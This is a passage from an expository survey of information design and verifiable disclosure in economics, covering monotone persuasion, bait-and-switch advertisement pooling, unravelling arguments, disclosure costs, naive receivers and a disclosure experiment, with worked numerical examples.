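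Restricting the sender to monotone policies can lower her payoff. The prosecutor, for example, faces only two states, so without randomisation she must either always reveal the state or reveal nothing, which at least halves her convictions. In *On Monotone Persuasion*, Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2025) show that with an S-shaped payoff and discrete states, the best monotone policy is still upper censorship, but the best unrestricted policy may require randomisation.

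With other payoffs, the sender may want to pool states while leaving out some that lie between them, even when the states fill an interval. Let the state be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that the sender loses the distance between the expected state and whichever of 0.4 and 0.6 is closer. She can avoid any loss by sending one message for states between 0.15 and 0.65, whose mean is 0.4, and another for all other states, whose mean is 0.6. No monotone policy can do this, because a pool that starts at 0 has a mean of 0.4 only if it extends to 0.8, and the remaining states are then all above 0.6. This payoff is m-shaped, with peaks at 0.4 and 0.6 and a dip between them. For m-shaped payoffs, Kolotilin and colleagues find that the best monotone policy reveals an interval of states and pools those on either side, while the best policy overall may need pools with gaps.

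More elaborate patterns also occur. In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin and colleagues describe the opposite extreme from full disclosure, in which the sender pairs the lowest state with the highest and works inwards. In a product recommendation example from *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026), the only optimal distribution of posterior means involves uncountably many pooling regions. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) considers rules about how informative the sender must be, and finds that where upper censorship is the natural policy, a stricter rule changes both the cutoff and how much she reveals above it.

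### Baits and switches

In the school example, the sender cares only about the expected state. Rayo and Segal study a sender who also cares about the actual state, because she earns more in some states than in others when the receiver says yes.

Their sender might be an online platform that shows a user an advertisement. Advertisement i has probability p_i, earns the platform y_i per click and has relevance x_i to the user. He clicks if its expected relevance exceeds the value of his time, which is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability of a click equals expected relevance. A message therefore earns the platform the product of expected profit and expected relevance, E[y]·E[x]. Compared with revealing advertisements i and j, Rayo and Segal show that pooling them changes its expected profit by

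−[p_i p_j/(p_i + p_j)] · (y_i − y_j)(x_i − x_j).

Pooling two advertisements raises profit if the more profitable one is less relevant. It leaves the average click rate unchanged but moves clicks from the relevant advertisement to the profitable one. If the same advertisement is both more profitable and more relevant, pooling moves clicks to the less profitable one and lowers profit.

Suppose that the platform has three equally likely advertisements.

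| Advertisement | Profit per click | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 12 | 1.0 |

If the platform discloses nothing about A, B and C, the user clicks two-thirds of the time and the platform earns 8 per click on average, so its expected profit is 5.33. It can do better by separating C, which is both more profitable and more relevant than the average of A and B. The user then always clicks on C and clicks half of the time when he sees the message that pools A and B, which raises the platform's expected profit to 6.

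Splitting A from B as well would reduce it to 4.93. The user would click on A 90% of the time instead of 50%, but each click on A earns only 2. His clicks on B, which earn 10 each, would fall from 50% to 10%. In Rayo and Segal's terms, A is the bait and B the switch. The user knows this and clicks only as often as the average relevance justifies, but pooling still lowers his expected surplus from 0.30 under full disclosure to 0.25.

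The ratio r also explains this result. The user's action is his click rate, which equals expected relevance, so r is the profit per click and does not vary with the action. If no two advertisements are equally relevant, Catonini and Stepanov's two conditions therefore cover every case, and full disclosure is optimal if and only if profit per click never falls as relevance rises.

With many advertisements, the platform may have to choose among several profitable pools. Rayo and Segal prove that on a graph of profit against relevance, the members of any optimal pool lie on a straight line that does not slope upwards. If no three advertisements lie on one line, each message covers at most two. An advertisement may share messages with several partners, but it is either the bait in all of them or the switch in all of them. Expected profit and expected relevance rank any two messages the same way,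 since otherwise the platform would gain by merging them. These results assume that the user's outside option is uniformly distributed, although Rayo and Segal extend several of them to other distributions.

Dworczak and Kolotilin explain the pooling as a compromise between two aims. The value of a message can be written as

E[y]·E[x] = ¼ (E[x + y])² − ¼ (E[x − y])².

The platform wants to reveal as much as possible about the sum of profit and relevance, because the square of the sum is convex, and as little as possible about their difference, because the square of the difference enters with a minus sign. It cannot do both perfectly, since a message about one may also be informative about the other. When profit and relevance vary continuously, the optimal policy under regularity conditions reveals a weighted sum of the two and pools all combinations that lie on the same downward-sloping line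 segment.

### Where splitting stops

The pools that remain in these examples reflect different disagreements between sender and receiver. The platform keeps A and B together because of the direction of the user's response, since more information would raise his clicks on the advertisement that earns less and lower them on the one that earns more. The school wants the employer to hire more of the best students, and he would if he knew who they were, but it keeps its pool because of the size of his response. If the school divided the pool at an ability of 5/8, hiring would rise only from 68% to 91% in the upper half and would fall to 41% in the lower half.

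Some of these disagreements shrink if the sender cares about the receiver. Rayo and Segal show that the best policy reveals more as the platform puts more weight on the user's surplus. In the example, the platform would stop pooling A and B once it weighted the user's surplus more than 20 times as heavily as profit.

Rayo and Segal find that full disclosure becomes optimal if the platform can also tax or subsidise each click, because the price removes the disagreement. With a tax t, the user clicks with probability E[x] − t and the platform earns E[y] + t per click. As long as the click rate stays between 0 and 1, the best tax makes both equal to half of E[x + y], so the platform earns ¼ (E[x + y])² from the message. The tax removes the term that gave the platform a reason to hide information, leaving a convex payoff.

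## Would the sender disclose everything without commitment?

A sender who cannot commit to a policy learns the state and then chooses the message that suits her best. She may withhold evidence, but she cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that in a broad class of these evidence games she reveals everything, even in some cases where she would have committed to silence if she could.

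### How silence collapses

A seller knows whether the quality of her product is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The buyer thinks each is equally likely and pays a price equal to the quality he expects. The seller can prove her quality at no cost or say nothing, and she wants the highest possible price.

If the seller stayed silent regardless of her quality, the price would be 2.5. But a seller with quality 4 would rather prove it and get 4. The buyer knows this, so he does not expect quality 4 from a silent seller. The remaining qualities, 1, 2 and 3, average 2, so a seller with quality 3 would now rather prove it too.

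| Qualities that silence might mean | Price after silence | Gain from proof for the best of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This process is called unravelling. Its rounds are steps in the buyer's reasoning and take no time. Grossman stresses that the buyer needs no experience of the seller's past behaviour. In equilibrium, the buyer takes silence to mean quality 1, and a seller with any higher quality proves it.

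A vague statement helps the seller no more than silence does. In Grossman's example, a seller of apples truthfully states that a box holds at least six. The buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". For the general case, Grossman supposes that the seller makes the same statement at two qualities that the buyer values differently. The buyer gains nothing on average at the price he pays, so at the higher quality he pays less than the good is worth to him. But the seller could then have got a higher price by proving that quality, so she would not have made the statement.

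Milgrom studies a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity sold, and a buyer who decides how much to order. In one odd equilibrium, the buyer resolves to ignore every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, including one he did not expect. In every equilibrium that remains, the salesman discloses all the information that matters to the buyer, and the buyer treats anything withheld with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

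If the argument holds, a law requiring sellers to disclose has no added effect when lying is already illegal. Grossman had in mind the question of whether disclosure laws are needed, since people often argue for them on the grounds that sellers hide facts that would cost almost nothing to reveal.

### What the argument needs

Each step of the argument depends on an assumption:

- The seller can prove her quality, or at least make a true statement that she could not have made with any lower quality.
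- Proof costs nothing, or little enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that, when the worst possible price is zero, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if the cost never exceeds the value disclosed.
- The buyer knows that the seller knows her quality, so she cannot pass off silence as ignorance.
- Whatever her quality, the seller wants the buyer to think it higher.
- The buyer is sceptical of silence, and he pays more for every improvement in what he believes. If he can choose among only a few actions, some pooling may survive, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out.

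The seller must also be able to communicate all her evidence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

A seller who cannot prove quality may be able to offer a warranty instead. Grossman's second model concerns products that differ only in how often they break down, and buyers who dislike risk. Suppose that a machine is worth 10 to the buyer if it works and 2 if it breaks, and that the seller promises to pay him 8 if it breaks. He ends up with 10 either way, so he will pay 10 without ever learning how reliable the machine is. The seller keeps 9.2 on average if one machine in ten breaks, and 6 if half of them do. She offers the full warranty at every level of reliability, because the buyer would take anything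 less as a sign that she was overcharging him for a poor machine.

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes two claims that the seller example combines. The first is that a fully revealing equilibrium exists if, for any vague message, the receiver can hold a skeptical belief that makes the message unprofitable to send. The second is that every equilibrium is fully revealing if each pool of types contains one who strictly prefers to prove her type.

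Seidmann and Winter (1997) and Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) extended the existence claim far beyond sellers and prices, with the 2014 paper covering groups of players who share evidence before they act. Their central assumption, as Ali and colleagues describe it, is that every message has a worst-case type, meaning a type that could have sent the message and that no other type able to send it would want to be mistaken for. If the receiver attributes each vague message to its worst-case type, nobody gains by being vague.

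For the seller, the worst-case type is the lowest quality that her statement allows. A worst-case type can also exist when some types do not want the receiver to think as highly of them as possible. For example, a sender with a constant bias of b = 0.3 wants the receiver's action to exceed the state by 0.3. In state 0 she would like an action of 0.3, so she would rather have the receiver know the state than think it is 1. In state 1 she would much rather he know the state than think it is 0. The worst-case type of any message is the lowest state it allows. The game unravels here too, because the highest type in any pool gets an action below her state and can bring it closer to what she wants by proving the state.

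### The average type and the best type

Unravelling and splitting both replace a pooling message with the truth, but they rest on different comparisons. Let a message leave the receiver with belief q, and let a be the action he then takes. By the belief test, a committed sender gains by revealing the state instead if

Σ q(ω) [V(ω,â(ω)) − V(ω,a)] > 0.

The message unravels if the term in brackets is positive for at least one state in the pool. An average can be positive only if at least one of its terms is. So if a committed sender would gain by splitting a pool, some type would leave that pool in an evidence game. The converse is false, because one type may want to leave a pool that benefits the sender on average.

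Suppose the seller's payoff is the square root of the price. All four types still want a higher price, so the game unravels as before.

| Quality | Payoff with proof | Payoff if all types are silent | Gain from proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.58 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| Average | 1.54 | 1.58 | −0.04 |

A seller who could commit before learning her quality would choose silence and get a utility of 1.58, because her utility is the square root of the price, which is concave. Without commitment she gets 1.54 on average, equivalent to a certain price of 2.36. Before learning her quality, she would therefore give up 0.14 of the price of 2.5 to bind herself to silence. But once she knows that her quality is 3 or 4, she prefers to disclose it, so the buyer lowers his estimate of her quality whenever she stays silent.

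The curvature of the seller's payoff does not affect the outcome of the evidence game, which depends only on how each type ranks the possible prices. If her payoff were the square of the price, the game would unravel in the same way, but a committed seller would now choose full disclosure too, because she would get 7.5 on average from it and 6.25 from silence. If her payoff were the price itself, commitment would not help her, since every policy yields 2.5 on average. Voluntary disclosure is therefore not evidence that sellers would have chosen full disclosure in advance.

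The seller with the square-root payoff loses from unravelling because she already knows her quality. If she did not, and the buyer could see which test she ran, she could run an uninformative one and sell at 2.5. Unravelling would then help her, because a sceptical buyer would force her to show whatever the test found, as if she had committed to do so. This is the logic behind Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that a sender who runs a public test does no worse if she can conceal the outcome.

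### When full disclosure is optimal, commitment adds nothing

If full disclosure is optimal for a sender who can commit, she gets the same payoff in each state with or without commitment, as long as she can prove every state at no cost.

Let W(ω) be the sender's payoff in state ω in some equilibrium of the evidence game, and let v(ω), as before, be her payoff when the receiver knows the state. Assume that the receiver has a single best action whenever he knows the state, and that the prior gives every state positive probability.

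1. She can always prove the state, so W(ω) ≥ v(ω) for every ω. Grossman's proof uses this inequality for prices, and Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, call it incentive compatibility.
2. Her equilibrium strategy turns states into messages, and the receiver responds optimally to each of them. A committed sender could adopt the same strategy as her policy, so Σ p(ω) W(ω) is no more than the best commitment payoff. Ali and colleagues make the same observation about their own disclosure game.
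3. If full disclosure is optimal under commitment, the best commitment payoff is Σ p(ω) v(ω). Hence Σ p(ω) [W(ω) − v(ω)] ≤ 0.

By the first step, no term in this sum is negative, so every term must be zero and W(ω) = v(ω) in every state. With a continuum of states, the same argument gives equality in all states except a set of probability zero.

The proof does not assume monotone preferences or a receiver who responds finely. For example, the sender with a constant bias of 2 gets a payoff of −4 in every state in any equilibrium, whether or not she can commit.

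Milgrom's proof of unravelling has the same structure. Each type's report must lead the buyer to expect at least her true quality. The buyer's expectations must also average to the true average quality, so they are correct for every type. This is in effect the payoff argument for a seller whose payoff is the expected quality, for whom every policy is optimal, including full disclosure. The proof also applies to the seller with the square-root payoff because she ranks prices in the same way, even though full disclosure is not optimal for her.

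Although the payoffs are equal, the receiver does not always learn the state. Types can stay pooled in equilibrium if each is indifferent between staying in the pool and proving the state. This happens in the castle example once the receiver can rule out one castle, because he then wins whatever the sender tells him. If the belief test for full disclosure holds strictly, every pool contains a type who strictly gains by leaving it, so every equilibrium is fully revealing. Kolotilin and colleagues give conditions that rule out ties. If the prior has full support and a regularity condition they call "twist" holds, full disclosure is the only optimal policy whenever it is optimal.

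With finitely many states, the belief test also guarantees that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, even without worst-case types. Suppose the receiver gets an unexpected vague message and suspects only the types who gain most from it, compared with proving the state. Their gains depend on his response, which in turn depends on whom he suspects. A fixed-point argument shows that some belief puts weight only on the types who gain most given his response to that belief, provided that his response varies continuously with his belief or that he can randomise between equally good actions. All the types he suspects then have the same gain, and no other type who could have sent the message has a larger one. By the belief test, the average gain of the suspected types is not positive, so nobody gains from sending the message.

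For example, suppose the states are 0 and 1, and the receiver's action a equals the probability he gives to state 1. The sender gets 4a² − 3a in state 0 and 4(1 − a)² − 3(1 − a) in state 1. In either state, she gets 0 if the receiver knows the state and 1 if he is sure of the wrong one. There is therefore no worst-case type to which he can attribute silence, since each type would gain from being mistaken for the other. Pooling the states with probability q on state 1 gives her −2q(1 − q) on average, so full disclosure, which gives her 0, is optimal. The receiver can still deter silence by believing that the two states are equally likely when she is silent, because he then chooses a = 1/2, which gives her −1/2 in either state.

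When full disclosure is not optimal, the inequalities allow the sender's payoff without commitment to be anywhere from the full-disclosure payoff to the commitment payoff. The prosecutor gets only the full-disclosure payoff. If she knows who is guilty and can prove it, but cannot commit, she convicts 30% of defendants instead of 60%. She would convict every guilty defendant, with proof if necessary. If a vague message also led to conviction, she would send it for every innocent defendant, and the judge would stop believing it. Titova and Zhang show that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action, chosen from a finite set, can reach the commitment payoff if and only if some optimal policy gives every type at least v(ω) and leads to a single action in each state. The prosecutor's optimal policy fails the second requirement because it convicts some of the innocent but not others.

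### If she can run tests in secret

A sender may be able to commit to only some of her information-gathering. Dai and colleagues study a sender who runs one public test and may run others in secret. They prove that her expected payoff in every equilibrium lies between the full-disclosure payoff and the commitment payoff. She can secure the lower bound by choosing a public test that reveals the state, and the upper bound holds for the same reason as in an evidence game.

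How much she loses within this range depends on what the receiver knows about her. In the leading example, the sender's payoff equals the receiver's action, which is 0 if he believes the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between. With a prior of 1/4, full disclosure gives her an expected payoff of 0.75. Her best public test moves his belief to either 0 or 1/3 and would give her 1.5. But when his belief is 1/3, she is tempted to secretly run another test that reveals the state and show him the result only if it is good, which would raise his action from 2 to 3.

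If the receiver knows exactly how many secret tests the sender can run, she can remove his suspicion by running that many uninformative tests and showing him all the results. She then gets 1.5 in every equilibrium. If the number she might be able to run has no limit, he can always suspect that she has hidden one more result. Dai and colleagues show that there is then an equilibrium in which she reveals the state at once and gets only 0.75.

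If full disclosure is optimal under commitment, the two bounds coincide and secret tests cannot change the sender's expected payoff. This case cannot arise in the model of Dai and colleagues, who assume finitely many actions, a sender who cares only about the action, a receiver with a strictly best action in each known state, and a unique optimal policy. The receiver still takes his best action when he is very slightly unsure of the state. So if the sender prefers his action in one state to his action in another, she can do better than full disclosure by sending the better state's message in a few cases of the worse state. If she gets the same payoff in every known state, slightly noisy policies do as well as full disclosure, which contradicts uniqueness. The argument for the two bounds relies on none of these assumptions, so it also covers cases such as the sender with a constant bias.

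Arieli and Stewart remove the public test as well, so the receiver sees only what the sender chooses to show him. If the optimal policy under commitment is vague, she has to adjust her tests because she can repeat them. In one of their examples, a product is good or bad with equal chance, and the receiver adopts it if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. A committed sender would use a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Suppose instead that she has one secret test half of the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on, and that she reports a pass if she gets at least one. Each test must then pass only a fifth of the bad products, so that a third of them still pass at least once. A test that reveals the state needs no adjustment, because repeating it gives the same result.

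Arieli and Stewart's main theorem relies on a response that is bad enough for the sender in every state to deter deviations, but full disclosure needs less than this. A prosecutor who wants correct verdicts has every reason to tell the truth, yet the judge has no such response, because the prosecutor is happy with a conviction when the defendant is guilty and an acquittal when he is innocent. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they add a result with a different condition, which lets the response depend on which states the evidence has ruled out. When full disclosure is optimal and each state calls for a different action, the response must be no better for the sender, in each remaining state, than revealing that state. The fixed-point argument above shows that the receiver always has such a response, so there is an equilibrium that gives the sender her full-disclosure payoff.

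The sender might get less, depending on how the receiver treats unexpected proof. The main theorem lets him believe anything after seeing such proof, so the judge may acquit whatever the prosecutor shows him. If she wants correct verdicts, she then gets them in 70 of 100 cases instead of all 100. The added result requires the receiver to rule out any state that the evidence excludes. Since the sender can always run at least one test, she can then secure the full-disclosure payoff by running one that reveals the state and showing the result. If full disclosure is optimal under commitment, she gets exactly this payoff, on average, in every equilibrium.

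*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a sender who learns in secret and then decides what to prove. She gets the full-commitment payoff if she can prove news that is better than the prior and each type has a message that no lower type can send.

With secret tests, the equality holds only on average, whereas a sender who already knows the state gets v(ω) in every state. Suppose the seller in the earlier example, whose payoff is the price, does not know her quality, and the buyer knows she can run exactly one test. In one equilibrium, she runs an uninformative test, shows him the result and sells at 2.5 whatever her quality. Switching to a test that reveals quality would give her the same 2.5 on average, and if she learned after the uninformative test that her quality was 4, she would have no test left to prove it.

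## What stops an uncommitted sender from disclosing everything?

Suppose a seller's quality ω is uniform between 0 and 1, and a buyer pays the quality he expects. If she can prove ω at no cost and he knows that she knows it, he pays a silent seller the average quality of those who stay silent. Any silent seller above that average would gain by proving her quality, so only the lowest type has nothing to gain from proof. A seller who commits to a policy in advance isn't under this pressure to disclose. If her payoff is the price, every policy gives her 1/2 on average, so she is indifferent among them unless some obstacle gives her a reason to prefer one.

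### When proof is costly

Jovanovic, in 1982, and Verrecchia, in 1983, studied sellers who must pay to disclose. Let the cost be c, and suppose that types below some threshold t stay silent. The buyer then takes a silent seller's quality to be uniform between 0 and t, and he pays t/2. A seller of type t must be indifferent between proof and silence:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent and sell at 0.1, while the other 80% prove their quality. The average price is still 1/2, but the seller pays 0.1 in 80% of cases, so she keeps 0.42 on average. If the cost is 1/2 or more, nobody discloses.

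A committed seller with this payoff would never pay the disclosure cost. If she commits to silence, she gets 1/2 whatever her quality. Without commitment she can't keep to silence, because a seller of quality 0.9 would rather pay 0.1 to disclose and sell at 0.9. The cost makes an uncommitted seller disclose less, but she still discloses more than she would have chosen in advance.

The cost of proof also matters to a committed seller who strictly prefers disclosure. Suppose her payoff is the square of the price, less any cost of proof, and silence is her only free message. Hiding a state saves her c, but pooling reduces her payoff by the average squared distance between the hidden states and their mean. She therefore hides every state within √c of that mean. If c = 0.01, these states form an interval of length 0.2, and she is indifferent to where it lies. An uncommitted seller with the same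 payoff stays silent only if her quality is below about 0.12, the value of t at which t² − c = (t/2)².

*Random Disclosure Costs* mentions two common interpretations of disclosure costs, the expense of verifying a claim and the harm that follows when competitors, regulators or customers learn the facts. Commitment may remove the verification expense, since a buyer who knows that the policy binds the seller can believe her without further proof, but it does not reduce the harm from disclosure.

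### When the buyer doubts that she knows

Dye, in 1985, and Jung and Kwon, in 1988, considered a seller who may have no information and cannot prove that she has none. Let β be the probability that she is informed. Proof is free again, so an informed seller stays silent only if her quality is below the price that silence brings. This price is therefore the threshold t itself. It must equal the average quality of all silent sellers, some of whom are uninformed and have an average quality of 1/2:

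t = [(1 − β)·½ + βt·(t/2)] / [(1 − β) + βt].

If β = 1/2, this simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For other values of β, the solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − β).

| Probability that the seller is informed | Informed types who stay silent |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | below 0.41 |
| 0.75 | below 0.33 |
| 0.90 | below 0.24 |
| 0.99 | below 0.09 |

The threshold falls slowly. Even if only one seller in a hundred is uninformed, the worst 9% of informed types can hide behind her.

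This obstacle gives a committed seller no reason to withhold. If she binds herself to disclose whatever she learns, the buyer will take silence to mean that she learned nothing and will pay 1/2. She is still indifferent between policies if her payoff is the price, and she strictly prefers to disclose everything she learns if her payoff is the square of the price.

Commitment is valuable when buyers doubt that the seller is informed, because an uninformed seller can't prove her ignorance. If the seller could prove every state at no cost, commitment would add nothing when full disclosure is optimal. With β = 1/2 and a payoff equal to the square of the price, a committed seller gets 0.292 on average and an uncommitted one gets 0.276. Without commitment, some informed sellers also stay silent, which lowers the price after silence from 0.5 to 0.41 and hurts the uninformed seller.

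### When only the seller knows the cost

*Random Disclosure Costs* treats both obstacles as special cases of one. The seller privately learns her quality ω and her cost of disclosure c, which may be random and may depend on ω. She discloses if ω − c is at least the price P that silence brings. In a partial-disclosure equilibrium, that price satisfies

P = E[ω | ω < P + c].

If every sender has the same disclosure cost, this is the model of Jovanovic and of Verrecchia. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it is the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon, where an infinite cost means the sender has nothing to disclose. The two obstacles can also occur together. If half of sellers are informed and proof costs them 0.1, informed sellers with quality below about 0.52 stay silent.

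How the cost of proof varies with quality can matter more than its average size. Suppose proof costs the seller 40% of her quality, or 0.2 on average. If types below some positive t stayed silent, the price after silence would be t/2. Type t could keep 0.6t by proving her quality, so types just below t would also gain by disclosing. No such threshold can hold, and everyone discloses, even though the average cost is twice the flat cost that silenced a fifth of sellers. The seller keeps 0.3 on average, whereas she would have kept 0.5 by committing to silence.

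If proof costs more than half of quality, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody discloses and the price is 1/2. The same equation describes Akerlof's market for lemons, in which an owner can sell an asset at a common price or keep it and enjoy part of its value. Selling the asset corresponds to staying silent, and keeping it corresponds to disclosing. A lemons market in which nobody sells therefore corresponds to complete unravelling, in which every sender discloses.

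When several equilibria exist, the paper selects the one with the highest price after silence. The argument is that a seller in any other equilibrium could ask the buyer to interpret her silence as he would in the selected one. The sellers who would gain from this are exactly those who would stay silent in the selected equilibrium, so the buyer has reason to agree. Under this rule, unravelling is selected only when no equilibrium has partial disclosure.

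Even a flat cost of proof may rule out an equilibrium in which every type discloses. In the uniform example, the gap between a type t and the average of the types below her is t/2, which falls below any positive cost as t approaches zero, so some types must stay silent. The gap need not shrink this way if very bad outcomes are common. When ω has the density ½e^(−|ω|), and so has no lowest value, the average of the types below t is exactly 1 less than t for every t up to zero, and more than 1 less for higher t. The marginal type then loses at least 1 if she is taken for an average silent seller, so she always prefers proof if it costs less than 1.

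The paper shows that a fully revealing equilibrium always exists if the seller can also separate herself by visibly wasting money. In the uniform example where the buyer is unsure whether the seller is informed, an uninformed seller would publicly waste 0.5 and then sell at 0.5. Informed sellers would all prove their quality, because the buyer would pay nothing to a seller who stayed silent without wasting money. With β = 1/2, this halves the seller's average payoff, since she keeps nothing when she is uninformed.

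In the paper's selected equilibrium, higher costs reduce disclosure and greater uncertainty about quality increases it. If quality were uniform between 0 and 2, a cost of 0.1 would keep 10% of types from disclosing instead of 20%. Greater uncertainty about the cost, however, can reduce disclosure. When costs are normally distributed, it does so if the average cost is low enough or the uncertainty is already large.

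The paper then applies the model to 19,060 annual observations of firms whose managers could forecast earnings. The two older models predict that no firm forecasts earnings below a certain threshold, but managers often forecast bad news. The estimated cost of disclosure, measured in standard deviations of earnings per share, has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 4.0. If costs are normally distributed, about a third are negative, so those firms would gain from a forecast even if it left their share price unchanged. The estimated cost is best read as everything that affects disclosure apart from the share price, not as an expense. The estimates assume that this cost is unrelated to the news, and without that assumption the data are consistent with a range of values.

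### When the buyer has few choices

So far the buyer has paid a little more for every improvement in expected quality. Suppose instead that the price is fixed and he buys only if he expects quality to be at least 3/4. The seller gets 1 from a sale and nothing otherwise. Under full disclosure, she sells a quarter of the time. If she can commit, she can pool all qualities above 1/2, which average 3/4, and sell half the time.

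An uncommitted seller can do the same. If her quality is above 1/2, she truthfully states that it is at least 1/2, and the buyer buys. A seller of quality 0.9 would gain nothing by proving more, and one of quality 0.4 can't make the statement. Coarse responses therefore give both committed and uncommitted sellers a reason to pool, and in this example they pool the same qualities.

Titova and Zhang show that if the receiver has two actions, the sender always prefers one of them, and the state varies continuously, then some equilibrium gives the sender her full commitment payoff. The prosecutor falls short of that payoff because she has only one kind of innocent defendant and needs the judge to convict some of them but not others. Suppose the evidence also sorts the 70 innocent defendants in every hundred into seven equally common kinds. She can then truthfully say of 60 defendants that each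 is either guilty or one of the first three kinds of innocent. The judge puts the probability of guilt at 1/2 and convicts. She can't truthfully say this of the other innocent defendants.

With two actions and finitely many states, the uncommitted sender's shortfall is less than the probability of the state that her ideal policy would have to divide. The shortfall disappears as the states become more finely distinguished. These distinctions need not matter to the receiver. Titova and Zhang show that random labels on the evidence also work, provided that the sender can prove which label she received.

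With three actions, the sender may lose something. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information*, quality is again uniform, and the buyer can buy nothing, a product, or the product bundled with an add-on. He buys the bundle if expected quality is at least 3/4 and the product alone if it is between 1/2 and 3/4. The seller earns 1 on the bundle and a smaller amount on the product alone. The table gives her average profit.

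| Profit on the product alone | Full disclosure | Best equilibrium without commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.609 | 0.613 |

Under the best policy in the second row, the seller sells the product alone when quality is between 0.31 and 0.69. She sells the bundle when quality is above 0.69 or between 0.25 and 0.31, so the bundle's pool has a gap. A seller who proves her quality can sell the bundle only if that quality is at least 0.75, so no seller who is supposed to sell only the product could sell the bundle this way. The policy is therefore an equilibrium without commitment.

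In the third row, the product alone is more profitable, and a committed seller would sell it at qualities up to 0.83. Without commitment, a seller whose quality is between 0.75 and 0.83 would prove it and sell the bundle, so in the best equilibrium she sells the product alone only at qualities up to 0.75. This costs her less than 1% of her profit, far less than full disclosure would.

The paper finds more generally that commitment has no value when the sender's payoff rises fast enough as the receiver takes higher actions. With three actions and a prior density that never falls, this holds if the highest action is worth more than twice as much to her as the middle one, with the lowest worth zero. Milgrom's salesman can also attain his commitment payoff if the buyer must order whole units, under conditions on the buyer's utility and the prior.

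A receiver who is easier to persuade can make the sender worse off. The paper describes an expert who wants a voter to prefer a bill to an amended version, and the amended version to no bill. If the voter comes to like the original bill more, the expert can win support for it at lower states. But the expert also becomes more tempted to prove those states, which limits how often he can credibly recommend the amended version. When he falls short of his commitment payoff, this loss may outweigh the gain.

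Full disclosure remains an equilibrium in all these examples, but there are also equilibria that give the sender any payoff between what she gets from full disclosure and the best she can get. A law that requires disclosure can therefore help the buyer even though the seller could prove everything voluntarily.

### When the buyer is not sceptical enough

Unravelling also needs a buyer who thinks about why the seller is silent. Suppose that proof is free and that the buyer again pays the quality he expects, but that a share λ of buyers read nothing into silence and pay 1/2. The others understand the seller's strategy and pay t/2. She does not know which kind she faces, so the threshold satisfies

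t = λ·½ + (1 − λ)·(t/2), which gives t = λ/(1 + λ).

If half of buyers are naive, types below 1/3 stay silent.

A committed seller would hide even more. Sophisticated buyers pay what the good is worth on average under any policy, so she can gain only from naive buyers. When she is silent, they overpay if her quality is below 1/2 and underpay if it is above. She therefore hides every quality below 1/2, however few naive buyers there are. If half the buyers are naive, she gets 0.563 on average, compared with 0.556 without commitment. An uncommitted seller hides less because at quality 0.45, for example, she would get only 0.375 by staying silent under the committed seller's policy but 0.45 by disclosing.

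Laboratory evidence suggests that some receivers are naive in this way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had subjects play a simple disclosure game and asked them what they believed about each other. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Senders therefore seem to have understood the game well and to have withheld information because it worked.

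Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which unravelling also failed. Field data alone do not show which obstacle was responsible, since a restaurant may also face costs or have customers who can only choose whether to eat there.

### What happens when commitment varies

Fréchette and colleagues varied commitment and the rules for messages in the experiment with one red and two blue balls. They recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University for 24 sessions. Each subject was a sender or a receiver throughout and played 25 paid rounds, with changing partners and full feedback after every round. The sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess. The sender's announced policy determined the message with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the treatment. She could send any message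 in half of the treatments, and could only prove the colour or stay silent in the rest.

The theory predicts that commitment makes a sender reveal less if she can only prove the ball's color or stay silent, and more if she can say what she likes. Without commitment, she reveals everything in the first case and nothing in the second. Full commitment should lead to the same intermediate outcome in both. When she can lie, she says "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. When she can't, she stays silent for those same balls and proves that the other blue ones are blue. Silence then leaves the probability of red at exactly 1/2, and the receiver guesses red. So to gain from commitment when she can't lie, she has to withhold good news and prove some of the bad.

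The table shows how informative senders were in the last ten rounds, measured as before by the correlation between the true colour and an ideal Bayesian's guess.

| Probability that the announced policy applies | Proof or silence: predicted | Proof or silence: observed | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
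| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

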